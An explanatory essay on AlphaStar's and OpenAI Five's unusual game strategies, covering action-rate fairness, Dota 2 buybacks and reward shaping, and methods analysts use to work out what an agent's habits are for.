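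| AlphaStar's race | AlphaStar, average | People, average | AlphaStar, peak | People, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 |

Vinyals and colleagues emphasise that AlphaStar's peak action rates were lower than those of human players. That is a real change from December, but the human peaks may be a poor standard. The highest in the Zerg games was 4,166 actions a minute, or about 69 a second, which nobody can reach with separate clicks. It probably came from holding down a key, as in Serral's case, and a person can't fight that way.

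Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, argued that the new conditions were still unfair. He studied the final agents' 90 online games and built a small reproduction of the system. In the Protoss games, he found that AlphaStar made fewer actions per minute than its opponents (200 against 247) but more effective ones (182 against 154). At one moment, a human opponent was making 461 actions per minute, of which only 48 were effective, while AlphaStar was making 221, all of them effective.

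Liu then tried to exclude camera movements and got 124 effective actions for AlphaStar against 78 for people, an advantage of 58%. This figure is doubtful because he multiplied the effective actions by the share of actions that weren't camera movements, while DeepMind notes that the game's APM counter already excludes camera movements. If the count of effective actions excludes them too, Liu subtracted them twice, and the advantage was about 18%. He also compared AlphaStar with the people it played online, most of whom weren't top professionals.

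Liu's objection to the camera is stronger. He called it a "fake camera" because AlphaStar could still see and select its own units anywhere on the map. It also received the positions of enemy units outside the view, but not most other details, such as their type. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their agents could select distant units more flexibly than people can. Relying on TLO's judgement, they say the agents didn't seem to exploit this, which they attribute to the agents having learned from human games. TLO said that the camera version "doesn't always catch everything" when he attacked in several places at once, which suggests that the camera did limit AlphaStar.

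AlphaStar also still had an advantage in precision. Liu described a fight in which it used its workers to defend against Zerglings, the small, fast soldiers of the Zerg, and sent each injured worker back to the minerals without losing any. A person would have had to pick out the right workers from an overlapping crowd within seconds, and would have been wiser to retreat. Liu suspected that AlphaStar chose some of its aggressive tactics only because its control was accurate enough to carry them out. He proposed giving future agents an error rate and a limit of 120 effective actions a minute, so that they would have to win by strategy.

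### Comparing the two versions

Under these limits, AlphaStar still reached Grandmaster and its play still looked unorthodox to professionals, though it didn't dominate the best of them. So it could play very well and in strange ways without its December speed or the camera-free view.

AlphaStar's habits seem to have changed. Liu reports that the Protoss agent mostly harassed its opponents with Oracles and Adepts, light ranged soldiers that are good at killing workers. This is roughly what we would expect if massed Stalkers had depended on the old interface. But he was describing only its raids, so the agent may still have built many Stalkers. He also found that AlphaStar used nearly the same strategy in every game with each race. This is compatible with Kelazhur's remarks about how unusual the play was, since an agent can repeat one plan that no professional would use.

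DeepMind changed more than the limits between December and October. It trained the later agents for 44 days instead of 14, taught them three races instead of one, and restarted the league from agents that had only imitated people. It also tested them on four maps, against online opponents instead of invited professionals. Any of these changes could have made a tactic disappear. Longer training could also have partly hidden how much the limits weakened the agents, by improving their play in other ways.

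In a cleaner test, Vinyals and colleagues trained Protoss agents on one map and changed only the action limit. They rated each agent by its results against a fixed set of other agents, on a scale where the built-in Elite computer player scored 603. An agent with the normal limit scored 1,540. Halving the limit lowered the score by only 4 points, and cutting it to a quarter lowered the score by 121. Even with a tenth of the limit, or about 26 actions a minute, an agent scored 1,145, far above Elite. That is about one action every two seconds, so AlphaStar's training clearly taught it more than fast clicking. Elite is far below professional level, though, and speed may matter much more between strong players.

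Agents allowed to act faster did worse, scoring 1,411 with double the speed limit and 1,392 with no limit. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that these agents may have spent their training refining micro instead of learning varied strategies. If so, the critics were right that speed affects which strategies an agent learns, though DeepMind was also right that speed alone doesn't make an agent strong.

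DeepMind also tested the camera separately, using agents that had only imitated people. These agents beat Elite in 96% of games without a camera and 87% with one, so the camera roughly tripled their losses, from 4 in 100 games to 13. In January, DeepMind's camera agent had almost caught up with the agent without a camera after further training, so agents may learn to work around much of this handicap, at least against other agents.

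Neither test shows whether massing Stalkers was a good idea, because the published results include ratings and win rates but not the armies the agents built. To find out, someone would have to take the agent that beat MaNa, retrain it under a range of speed limits with everything else unchanged, and see at which limit it stopped massing Stalkers.

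## What did OpenAI Five do that surprised Dota 2 professionals?

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 by playing against itself from random starting settings, whereas AlphaStar began by imitating people. Dotabuff, a Dota 2 statistics site, analyzed OpenAI Five's two games against the world champions and found that it had still mostly arrived at strategies players had worked out over 15 years. The surprises were a few unconventional habits. It spent gold to revive heroes early in the game, let its weaker heroes take gold, gathered all five heroes early to attack, and kept fighting with heroes that were nearly dead.

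### The system and the match against OG

Five copies of one neural network each controlled one hero on the team. The copies couldn't send each other messages. They received almost the same observations, plus a signal that identified each copy's own hero. According to Berner and colleagues, the network chose an action 7.5 times a second and took 217 milliseconds on average to react to an event, slightly less than the 250 milliseconds typical of people in simple visual tests. It also received the health and position of every visible unit at once, while a person has to click around to check them.

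The researchers used handwritten rules to buy items, choose which abilities to improve and steer the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes. Until December 2018, they also used rules to decide when to revive a hero. The network therefore learned its most famous habit, its use of revivals, in the last four months of a ten-month training run.

The match took place on 13 April 2019 against OG, the team that had won The International, the game's biggest tournament, in 2018. By then the agent had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself, according to OpenAI (2019). It won the first game in 38 minutes and the second in 21. Irpan noted that one ranking had OG only eleventh in the world at the time. But the agent had also beaten three other professional teams in private, so he didn't think the result was a fluke.

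OG chose unorthodox heroes to exploit OpenAI Five's perceived weaknesses, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*. The Register (2019) reported that Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, a world champion who played for OG, said afterwards that he had thought his team had the first game "for sure". Either OG threw away a good position, or the position was worse than he thought.

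### Supports that took gold

Human teams divide their gold very unequally. Three lanes connect the two bases, and heroes earn gold there mainly by landing the killing blow on enemy creeps. Players call this farming. There isn't enough gold for everyone, so a team leaves most of it to one or two carries, heroes that become extremely strong once they can afford expensive items. Supports get by on little gold because their spells work well without items. They protect the carries and buy what the whole team needs.

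OpenAI Five divided its gold more evenly among its heroes than human teams usually do. In June 2018, OpenAI reported that the agent gave its supports a lot of early gold and experience (the points that raise a hero's level), which made the team's damage peak sooner. Dotabuff saw the same pattern in the agent's play against OG. In human games, a support may still be at level three after ten minutes, but all five of the agent's heroes were ready to fight by then, and together they seemed to have more levels than OG's heroes.

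The agent also moved its heroes between lanes far more than people do. If two heroes share a lane and one leaves, the other collects all the experience there, so the team loses little. The hero that left can give its team a three-against-two advantage somewhere else. Dotabuff wrote that this made sense in theory, and noted that the team CDEC had played similarly in 2015 and come second at The International.

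OpenAI Five divided gold less evenly among its heroes as training went on. Berner and colleagues write that it learned to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes, as human players do. Dotabuff probably saw in 2019 what remained of a stronger early tendency to share gold evenly.

Five moderately rich heroes are stronger than a normal team early in the game, but weaker later, once the opposing carry has its items. A team that shares its gold therefore needs to attack before then.

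### Early attacks with all five heroes

Each side has towers along every lane that shoot at approaching enemies, and attackers must destroy them to reach the base. Human teams usually farm first and gather for large attacks once their carry has a few important items. OpenAI Five gathered earlier and took towers before its opponents could organise a defence. About 18 minutes into the first game against OG, it killed three heroes in a row, brought its whole team to the middle lane and advanced.

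Relying on big group fights was risky in the early months of training. Berner and colleagues report that the agent either won in under 20 minutes or fell behind and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. Later versions still relied on these fights, but avoided them when behind and farmed instead.

The rules might have encouraged this style at first. Dota 2 gave each team a single courier at the time, but OpenAI's matches from June to early August 2018 allowed several. With more couriers, heroes can get healing items delivered more often and don't have to walk home, which plausibly favours a team that never stops attacking. But the researchers changed the training games to a single courier on 18 August 2018, and OpenAI announced that the OG match would use rules similar to those at The International in late August 2018. Extra couriers therefore didn't help the agent against OG.

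They could still have influenced the style OpenAI Five learned in its first seven weeks, because all its later training continued from there. Berner and colleagues also trained a second agent from scratch under the final rules, and it beat OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. They don't report whether the second agent attacked as early, which would have helped to answer this question.

### Fighting with little health left

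Human players tend to retreat when their hero is badly hurt. According to Berner and colleagues, OpenAI Five instead seemed very good at judging when an attack with a wounded hero was worth the risk.

Part of that sense probably depends on OpenAI Five's interface. Suppose a hero has 200 health left and the enemy's next spell will deal 180 damage. A player who knows only that the spell deals between 150 and 250 should retreat. An agent that receives the exact health of both heroes, and has faced the spell in millions of fights, can stay and win. Dotabuff made a similar point, that people can't know exactly how much health they will have after an enemy spell.

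But people may also be too careful. Nobody has published a comparison that separates the effect of excessive human caution from that of the agent's better information, so the agent's habit is weak evidence that professionals should take more risks.

### Buying heroes back

A dead hero returns after a delay that grows with its level. A player can pay gold to skip the delay, which is called a buyback. Professionals traditionally saved buybacks for emergencies late in the game, when a hero might stay dead for over a minute, long enough for the enemy to win. Hawk Live counts a buyback by OG's carry player in the final of The International 2018 among the game's great comebacks.

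OpenAI Five started buying back heroes much earlier. Dotabuff noted that from about level nine it instantly bought back most of them, often just to send them off to farm. When a human player does that, it is usually out of anger. During the first game Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote that in test games "the bots buy back, the humans laugh, and then the humans lose". Player.One credited the buybacks with turning that game around.

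It is possible to work out roughly what the agent was paying for. Valve's *Product Update* for version 7.11 of the game, from March 2018, sets the price at

$$C = 100 + \frac{N}{13},$$

where $N$ is the hero's net worth, the value of its gold and items together. For the delay, Valve gave 32 seconds at level nine and 100 at level 25 in its table for version 7.00. Valve's *Product Update* (2017) later adjusted levels 12 to 20. OG played version 7.21d, and Valve may have changed these numbers again by then, so the results below are approximate. The net worths are invented.

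| Hero | Net worth | Price of a buyback | Delay | Gold per second saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor support, level 9 | 2,600 | 300 | 32 s | 9.4 |
| Any hero on an even team, level 9 | 3,900 | 400 | 32 s | 12.5 |
| Rich carry, level 9 | 6,500 | 600 | 32 s | 18.8 |
| Rich carry, level 25 | 26,000 | 2,100 | 100 s | 21.0 |

Early buybacks are not especially expensive per second of respawn time saved. Dot Esports noted that the new formula made buybacks cost significantly more for wealthy heroes, which suits a team with no very rich heroes. Sharing gold makes the carry's buyback cheaper and the supports' buybacks more expensive, but the team's total cost is the same if everyone dies and buys back, because the price rises linearly with net worth.

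The hero on the even team pays 400 gold to buy back and avoids a 32-second wait to respawn. Getting back to the action takes perhaps seven of those seconds, which leaves 25. If the hero farms at 400 gold a minute, it earns about 167 gold in that time, so the team is about 233 gold worse off. If farming were the only benefit, the humans who laughed at the buyback would have been right.

The other 233 gold has to come from experience, kills or towers, and an attacking team can get much more of these from one extra hero. If each side has just lost one hero and only the attackers buy theirs back, they can fight five against four until the other side's hero returns. If all heroes deal damage at the same rate and each team concentrates its fire, a team's strength grows roughly with the square of its numbers. Five heroes then have a strength of 25 against 16 for four, so the fifth hero raises the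 team's strength by more than half. That can easily decide a fight, and the team that wins a fight can often destroy a tower afterward.

A team that planned to go home and farm after the fight gets only the 167 gold. Most human teams are in that position at level nine, because their carry isn't ready to attack. So the same buyback can be right for OpenAI Five and wrong for a normal human team, even with identical heroes, prices and delays.

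The advantage disappears if the other side buys back too. Dotabuff's *Let's Talk About Buybacks* (2021) describes a fight at that year's International in which all ten players bought back, for no apparent gain. But OpenAI Five's opponents could also buy back during the last four months of training, so the habit must at least have persisted against opponents that could do the same.

By 2021, a hero that bought back also had to wait eight minutes before doing so again, and its next death lasted 25 seconds longer. A hero that buys back in the twelfth minute can do so again in the twentieth. The early buyback therefore deprives the team of a later one only if the hero dies at a critical moment in between.

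### What the reward paid for

Given the arithmetic, early buybacks could make sense for a team that keeps attacking. But the agent may also have learned to buy back early because of how OpenAI rewarded it.

Each hero received 5 points for a win and many smaller rewards for things that players generally think are good. This is called a shaped reward.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Win | 5 to every hero |
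| Destroying an outermost tower | 2.25 to every hero |
| Destroying a barracks, a building in the enemy base | 6 to every hero |
| Gaining one gold | 0.006 to the hero that gains it |
| Spending one gold on items without the courier | 0.0006 to the hero that spends it |
| Dying | −1 to the hero that dies |

Destroying an outermost tower earns the five heroes a total of 11.25 reward points, the same reward as gaining 1,875 gold. They receive two thirds of it gradually as the tower loses health, so even an unfinished attack earns some reward. This could easily explain the early attacks on towers. A team also has to destroy towers before it can win, so the reward encouraged the agent to do something useful, but perhaps earlier than was best.

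The researchers had tried to keep the heroes apart because their agents tended to stay together in one lane, which earned more in the short term but gave up the gold in the other two. During training, they assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalised them for leaving. A later test suggested that this made little difference.

The reward for gold is more directly connected to buybacks. A hero gets points when it gains gold but doesn't lose them when it spends the gold. In the example above, the revived hero farms 167 gold and receives about 1 point for it. It loses no points directly for the 400 gold it paid, and misses at most 0.24 points that it could have earned by spending that gold on items. The agent's immediate reward therefore goes up even though the team has 233 less gold.

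The price of a buyback still matters in the long run, because a hero with fewer items wins fewer fights. The agent can learn this, but only through a long chain of later events, while the reward for farming is immediate. A reward function like this should therefore produce too many buybacks.

OpenAI also had to decide how much each hero should care about its teammates' rewards. It set this with a number that it called team spirit. If a hero earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

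$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho,$$

where $\tau$ is the team spirit. At 0, each hero gets only what it earns itself. At 1, all five share equally. Berner and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1 in the course of training, because heroes learn basic fighting faster when the reward depends on their own actions.

Team spirit, the fraction of each hero's reward that is shared equally among the team, could explain why the supports took gold. Killing a creep worth 40 gold earns 0.24 points. With a team spirit of 0.3, a support receives 0.182 points if it takes the gold and only 0.014 if it leaves the gold to the carry, so it has a strong reason to take it. With a team spirit of 1, every hero gets 0.048 points whichever hero kills the creep, so the support has no immediate reason to take the gold itself or leave it. It will leave the gold to the carry only if it has learned that a rich carry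 earns the team more reward later. This fits the report that gold became less evenly distributed among the agent's heroes with training, although nobody has published a test of the connection.

Team spirit may also have made wounded heroes more willing to keep fighting. OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so one team's gain was the other's loss. For example, a wounded hero might stay in a fight and die, allowing a teammate to kill an enemy. Ignoring the gold and experience from the two kills, a hero with no team spirit loses 1 point for its own death and gains 0.2 for the enemy's. With full team spirit, the five teammates share the 1-point loss equally, so the hero loses 0.2 and gains 0.2.

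Another part of the reward discouraged this boldness by taking away points as a hero's health fell. The last quarter of a hero's health was worth almost as much as the other three quarters together. The shaped reward alone would have made heroes protect that last quarter carefully, so it can't fully explain why they were so bold.

### Short-term gains or a gap in human play?

Brockman thought the agent's buybacks weren't very surprising, because it generally favoured tactics with short-term gains. Engadget's *AI defeated a top-tier 'Dota 2' esports team* similarly said that the agent won mainly because its early risks succeeded.

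The training settings partly support him. By the end of training, the agent discounted future rewards over a horizon of 840 seconds, so a reward eight minutes away counted about 56% as much as an immediate one. OpenAI also shrank every reward, except the one for winning, by 40% for each ten minutes of game time, because heroes earn much more late in the game. Together, these settings made a tower that falls in eight minutes worth about 38% of one that falls now. This discourages choices like saving a buyback for an emergency that may never come.

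But a horizon of 840 seconds, or 14 minutes, is long compared with a 32-second delay. The agent could also wait for a payoff, since it farmed when it was behind. Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued training it with longer ones. It won more as the horizon grew, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. The short horizon had therefore been losing that agent games, but they don't say whether it bought back less often after the change.

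In a smaller experiment, OpenAI also trained an agent with no reward except for winning or losing. It learned far more slowly than with intermediate rewards, but still consistently beat a scripted opponent. After watching its games, the team thought it played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. OpenAI Five's strong early game may therefore have depended heavily on the intermediate rewards.

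Brockman's explanation is compatible with people having missed something. Before March 2018, a hero that bought back earned less gold for a while after returning. Valve removed this penalty in the same update that changed the price. The penalty would have hurt most when a player bought back to farm, as OpenAI Five often did. Professionals may have kept a habit that suited the old rules, while the agent didn't learn to buy back until the penalty was gone.

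Dotabuff wrote in 2021 that professionals had started using buybacks to attack after OpenAI Five's public games, which suggests they had been overlooking a useful tactic. But Dotabuff gave no figures, and Valve's change might eventually have led players to the tactic anyway.

The two wins over OG don't show whether the buybacks were good strategy either. Dotabuff credited the wins mostly to correct split-second decisions, and an agent that fights that well can waste some gold and still win. Irpan wasn't sure whether the buybacks made sense or the agent was "just playing weird". A reasonable guess is that human players bought back too rarely and OpenAI Five did it too often, since its reward didn't directly penalize spending the gold.

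## How do analysts find such a strategy and work out what it is for?

Analysts first notice strategies by watching games. Most explanations of an agent's odd habits also come from watching, but it is weak evidence of what a strategy is for. Counts over many games are better evidence, and predictions that researchers decode from the agent's network can add to them. The strongest evidence comes from changing one condition and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Nobody has published an experiment that would show whether OpenAI Five's early buybacks were a discovery or a side effect of its reward, so that question remains open.

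### Watching replays

A StarCraft II replay stores every command, so an analyst can pause it, rewind it and look at any part of the map. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017), Penney, Dodge and colleagues studied how people use these controls. They put 20 students who played StarCraft into pairs, gave them a 16-minute replay, and told them that one of the two players was an AI that still had some flaws. Each pair talked aloud while trying to understand the AI's decisions, and wrote down the events that seemed critical to the outcome.

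Both players were in fact human professionals at a tournament, because the researchers couldn't find a program that played well enough. The students generally believed that an AI was playing, and one remarked that "he must have been programmed to spam", which is players' slang for repeating the same action. That was a reasonable conclusion from what the researchers had said, and it fitted the replay, but it was wrong. A replay shows commands, and very different causes can produce the same commands, so an explanation invented afterwards will usually fit.

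The pairs also missed events they cared about. Eight of the ten pairs listed new bases among the critical events, but only one pair noted all eight bases the players built. Penney and colleagues attributed nine of these misses to distraction by something else on the screen, which in eight cases was soldiers fighting or about to fight. The pairs noted scouting early on but mostly stopped mentioning it once the fighting began, although the scouting continued. For the same reason, a habit like AlphaStar's building of extra workers is easier to miss than an attack by Stalkers from three sides, which is hard to overlook.

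The pairs asked 202 questions aloud. Nearly three quarters were about what was happening, and only 21 were about why a player did or didn't do something. One talkative pair asked 13 of those 21, so the exact share doesn't mean much. Professional commentators rarely give reasons either. In *How the Experts Do It*, Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017) analysed what 16 commentators said during ten tournament games between people. Of 1,024 explanations, 27 covered why a player had done something and 6 why a player hadn't. The commentators had to keep up with a live game, and giving a reason takes time because it means connecting an earlier event with a later one. Broadcast commentary on agents is therefore probably a better record of what the agents did than of why they did it.

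The commentators could see the whole map, while each player saw only part of it. In the ten games they switched the display to one player's view 36 times, usually to check what that player's scouting had revealed. Analysts of an agent also need to check what it could see, and they have to be more careful, because an agent's view can differ from a person's in ways that don't appear on any screen.

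Behaviour that looks like recklessness or slow reactions can come from missing input, as with OpenAI Five's response to Shrapnel, a spell that damages heroes in an area. The agent walked into the area, took damage and walked out again. In an April 2019 Reddit question-and-answer session hosted by nadipity, a member of the OpenAI Five team, one user explained that the agent's input didn't include the spell's position, so the agent found out where the spell was by getting hurt. Another team member agreed. nadipity added that the team sometimes took a long time to realise that it was preventing the agent from doing something. For a while, for instance, the agent couldn't see or attack one hero's homing missile.

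Analysts also need to know which decisions the agent made itself. Another user asked whose idea it had been to buy healing salves instead of Tangoes, a healing item that a hero uses by eating a tree. nadipity replied that the team had originally ruled out Tangoes, partly because it hadn't given the agent information about all the trees in the game. A strategic explanation for the agent's choice of salves over Tangoes would therefore have been wrong, because the developers had made that choice.

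Experts' judgments of a program can also differ from its competition results. Dodge and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kim and colleagues asked 20 experienced players to rate StarCraft programs. The players gave more weight to things like decision-making, and their ranking differed from the programs' win rates in competitions. The players may still have been right, because the win rates came from matches between programs, and Dodge and colleagues suggest that some of the programs may have been less effective against people.

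### Counting across many games

A clip shows only that an agent did something once. Before calling it a habit, an analyst has to define the behaviour, count the occasions when the agent could have done it, and see how often it did. Analysts can easily forget to count the occasions, and then a consistent habit can look occasional. For example, if an agent sacrifices Oracles in 20% of its games and builds them in only 20%, it sacrifices them in every game where it builds them.

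A small sample of games gives only a rough estimate of how often an agent uses a strategy. If the agent uses it in three out of five independent games, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 15% to 95%, so the agent might use it occasionally or almost always. For 60 games out of 100, the interval is about 50% to 70%.

AlphaStar played only five games against MaNa, with a different agent in each, and a single game can't establish an agent's habits. The 30 online games it played with each race are much more informative, and the nearly identical strategy that Liu found in each set is good evidence of a habit.

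Clips are also misleading because somebody chose them. If an analyst checks 1,000 features of an agent's play and flags each one that had only a 1% chance of arising by luck, about ten will be flagged by luck alone. A simple remedy is to look for oddities in half of the games, then count how often the same oddities appear in the other half.

Choosing which games to watch causes a similar problem. When the public played OpenAI Five over a weekend in April 2019, people won only a tiny fraction of the games, and the team said in nadipity's session that it would watch those for anything unusual. Watching OpenAI Five's losses is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but a strange move in them may be just as common in its wins. The team would have to count the move in both to know whether it was related to losing.

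Counts taken during training can show when a habit appeared and whether it lasted. Vinyals and colleagues used such counts to report that the league's exploiters tried out new armies faster than the main agents. If an agent builds more of a unit every day for a week, the trend is unlikely to be noise. If its win rate also rises that week, the unit may not be the cause, since training improves many things at once. Counts also don't show why an agent builds a unit. The AlphaStar agent that favored Disruptors would have stood out in any tally of units, but only its developers could have told an analyst that it received a bonus for building one.

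Analysts can compare thousands of games more easily if they reduce each one to a short list of numbers. Krištofík and Hanková (2025), in *StarCraft strategy learning refinement using replay snapshotting*, did this for StarCraft: Brood War by recording selected features of each match at important checkpoints. These snapshots might show, for example, that one group of players had two bases and hardly any soldiers after five minutes, while another had one base and a small army. They extracted a set of strategies from a large collection of replays and wrote a program that could play them. The program won 56% of its games on a ladder for StarCraft programs.

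The snapshots therefore kept enough of each strategy for a program to use it with some success, but that doesn't prove the strategies match what the original players intended. Snapshots also miss whatever happens between checkpoints. A 40-second raid by two Oracles might appear only as a drop in the number of workers.

To find out what a habit leads to, an analyst also has to look at the order of events. *Strategy Extraction in Single-agent Games* (Vadakattu, Blom and Pearce, 2023) presents a method for this and tests it on three small single-player games, including a version of Pacman. The analyst picks an event, such as killing a ghost, and collects records of play in which it happens and records in which it doesn't. The method then compares how often every other event appears in the two sets, adjusting for length because longer records contain more of everything. Pacman moves constantly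 in both sets, so moving is uninformative. Collecting a power-up, which lets Pacman kill ghosts for a few moves, should be much more common in the records where a ghost dies.

After dropping the uninformative events, the method sorts the successful records into groups and compares pairs within each group. It uses a modified version of an algorithm that biologists use to compare DNA. The algorithm can find steps that two records share in the same order, even when other events come in between. The result is a short sequence of steps, such as "collect a power-up, then kill a ghost".

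Vadakattu and colleagues found plausible recipes in all three games. Finding them in a real-time strategy game would be much harder, because the opponent's choices also affect what happens next and someone has to decide what counts as an event, which is harder for "threatens the third base" than for "collects a power-up". The method also finds events that occur together, whether or not one causes the other. For example, if an agent buys a certain luxury only when it is already far ahead, the luxury will look like a step towards winning.

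### Reading predictions from the network

OpenAI's researchers examined their agent's internal state as well as its play. They wanted to know, for example, whether it planned an attack on a tower or just did whatever damage it could in the next few seconds. They attached small extra networks to the main network's memory, which carries information from one moment of the game to the next. They trained these networks to predict whether the team would win, how its five heroes would rank by total wealth at the end of the game, and which enemy buildings each hero would soon help destroy.

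The researchers let the extra networks that predicted wealth and buildings learn to read the main network's memory, but not change it. Otherwise, training might have stored information there just to make the predictions more accurate, and the researchers could have learned little from it about how the agent played. The win prediction did have a very small influence on the main network.

Training the win prediction was awkward because the agent learned from 30-second segments of play, and most segments end long before anyone has won. The researchers set the target $y$ for a segment ending at time $t_2$ as

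$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the segment ends in a win} \\ 0 & \text{if it ends in a loss} \\ \hat{y}(t_2) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat{y}(t_2)$ is the network's own estimate at the end of the segment. The final segments teach the network which late positions win. Its estimates for those positions then serve as targets for slightly earlier ones, and so on back towards the start of the game. The researchers found that this made the predictions reasonably accurate.

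The building predictions are easy to misread. The researchers discounted later events over a horizon of two minutes, so if a hero has probability $p$ of helping to destroy a building $t$ seconds from now, the output should be about

$$p\,e^{-t/120}.$$

A building that is certain to fall in 90 seconds gets an output of about 0.47, and so does one with a 47% chance of falling immediately. Someone who reads the output as an ordinary probability would think the agent was about as likely to attack as not, when the attack was practically certain.

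Jonathan Raiman, another member of the team, said in nadipity's session that a preliminary assessment of these predictions indicated that the agent committed to particular towers and objectives 60 to 90 seconds ahead. This is some evidence that the agent did more than react to what was in front of it. "Committed" may be too strong, though, because a spectator can also predict that a tower will fall if the enemy has abandoned it and a wave of creeps is marching towards it. The researchers could compare these predictions with those of a second predictor that uses the current state of the game but not the agent's memory. If the second predictor did just as well, the predictions made from memory would be no evidence of a plan. The researchers could also put defenders beside the tower at the last moment to see how readily the agent gave up the attack.

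OpenAI's researchers also looked at the agent's win estimates for the first game against OG. The estimate dropped about five minutes in, when the agent unexpectedly lost three heroes in quick succession. At about 18 minutes, the agent's position went from good to great when it killed an important enemy hero. Estimates from even an early, weak version of the agent they later trained from scratch gave some indication of which positions were promising, and they improved with training.

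At one point in that game, the agent estimated its chance of winning at 95%, while most of the team thought the position was even. Shortly afterwards it won a fight and pushed into OG's base. The estimate may have reflected an advantage that people had missed, but one correct forecast is poor evidence of that, since a forecaster who gave 95% in every even position would be right half the time. To check, the researchers would have to find all the moments across many games when the estimate was close to 95% and see whether the agent went on to win in about 95% of those cases.

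The agent also learned its estimates from games against itself, so the 95% figure was at best its chance of beating a copy of itself from that position. Its chance against OG could have been higher or lower.

Win estimates could still help to explain odd moves. Researchers could record the estimate just before and just after each early buyback. If it usually rose, they would know that the network associated early buybacks with winning. They wouldn't know whether that association was correct, because the same training games produced both the habit and the estimate.

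### Changing one condition

In Dota 2, the Radiant team, which starts in the lower left of the map, wins more often than its opponent. Many players attribute this to the tilted camera, which shows more of the map towards the top of the screen than towards the bottom. OpenAI Five, which has no camera, also won roughly 5% more often as Radiant. Some users in nadipity's session concluded that the camera didn't matter.

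OpenAI Five still had the advantage with the camera removed, which suggests that the map itself favours Radiant, at least for this agent. But OpenAI Five differs from human players in many other ways, and nadipity thought that its advantage probably had a different source from theirs, with some overlap. The result therefore doesn't show how much the camera contributes for people. Measuring that would require comparing the same people with and without the camera's tilt.

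An agent is easier to experiment on than a person, because a researcher can freeze it, copy it and put it in the same position a thousand times. OpenAI Five's use of wards would have been a good subject for such experiments, because the agent sometimes placed four on one spot. A ward is an item that a player leaves on the ground to watch the surrounding area, so a second one on the same spot shows nothing new.

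Its developers gave three different answers when a Reddit user asked why. One, posting as suchenzang, said the team's theory was that the agent dropped wards to keep item slots free for something more valuable. But the agent had learned the behaviour by itself, so "we can only theorize". Another, nadipity, pointed out that handwritten rules controlled ward purchases, and that a hero often used an unwanted item straight away, especially if its slots were full. A third, FakePsyho, called warding a mystery and thought the agent had been better at it in an earlier match, but said elsewhere in the session that bugs might cause some such failures.

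The slot theory fits the rules of the game well. A hero has six slots for items in use, and several wards can share one, so the hero has to place all of them to free the slot. The quickest way is to place them where the hero stands. The network also had the information it needed, because it had been receiving the number of empty slots and the next item the hero would buy since December 2018.

The agent's behavior could look the same if dropping unwanted wards were a useless habit. Dropping them does a hero very little harm, so training would have done little to remove the habit. Counting how often the agent drops wards when its item slots are full would not easily separate the two explanations. Heroes own more items later in the game, so anything the agent does more often late in the game will tend to coincide with full slots.

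The following hypothetical test, which OpenAI has not reported running, could separate them. An experimenter saves 1,000 positions in which a hero is carrying four wards, has no free slot and is about to get a valuable item. A frozen copy of the agent then plays on from each position under four conditions, which differ only in whether the hero has a free slot and whether a valuable item is coming. To free a slot, the experimenter removes a cheap item whose loss hardly weakens the hero. The experimenter counts how often the hero drops all four wards on one spot within 30 seconds.

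| Free slot? | Valuable item coming? | Drops expected if the purpose is to free a slot | Drops expected from a useless habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Frequent | Frequent |
| No | No | Rare | Frequent |
| Yes | Yes | Rare | Frequent |
| Yes | No | Rare | Frequent |

Suppose that the hero drops its wards in 60% of the runs under the original condition. If the rate falls to 5% when the hero has a free slot, the slot theory has passed a test it could easily have failed. If the rate stays at 60%, the theory is wrong. A fall to 40% would fit nadipity's account better, since a hero that has no use for wards would still drop some of them with a slot free.

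The experimenter would also need a control that swaps one cheap item for another without freeing a slot, because an unusual set of items might itself disturb the agent's play and reduce ward-dumping. Comparing the agent with an older version in the same positions would test FakePsyho's impression that its warding had become worse.

Even a clear result would only establish what triggers the behaviour. The agent might stack wards to free slots and still be making a mistake, because four wards in four different places could be more useful than an empty slot. To measure whether stacking helps, the experimenter could play the agent against a copy with a simple rule that stops it from stacking wards. The effect on winning is probably tiny. If stacking raised the agent's win rate from 50% to 51%, the experimenter would need about 20,000 games for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance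 level.

OpenAI could have run that many games. During the public event, nadipity relayed a colleague's remark that all the event's games so far added up to less play than about one minute of training. Outsiders couldn't run the test, because OpenAI had no plans to keep the agent available after that weekend.

Small effects also make a win poor evidence that the oddest move in it helped. Suppose that a strange habit either raises an agent's chance of winning from 90% to 92% or lowers it to 88%, and that an analyst considers both equally likely. After one win, the odds that the habit helps are $0.92/0.88$, or about 1.05 to 1, and after ten wins in a row they are still only about 1.6 to 1. A single loss would shift the odds by a factor of $0.12/0.08 = 1.5$ in the other direction, nearly cancelling the ten wins.

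## Why does training produce strategies that people do not use?

An agent learns whatever wins against its training opponents, and AlphaStar and OpenAI Five trained against other agents. People learn the same games from other people, who panic, forget to scout and copy whatever won the last tournament. After losing to AlphaStar, MaNa noticed that his game relied on forcing human mistakes. An agent that never plays against people has little reason to learn to force those mistakes. It may instead have to learn to survive an attack that a sensible person would not try, because some other agent tries it in every game.

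### Going round in circles

Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by playing against the latest copy of itself, and starts with rock. Paper beats rock, so training moves the agent to paper. Its opponent is now a copy that plays paper, so the agent moves to scissors, and then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, so the agent appears to improve steadily even though it is back where it began after three steps.

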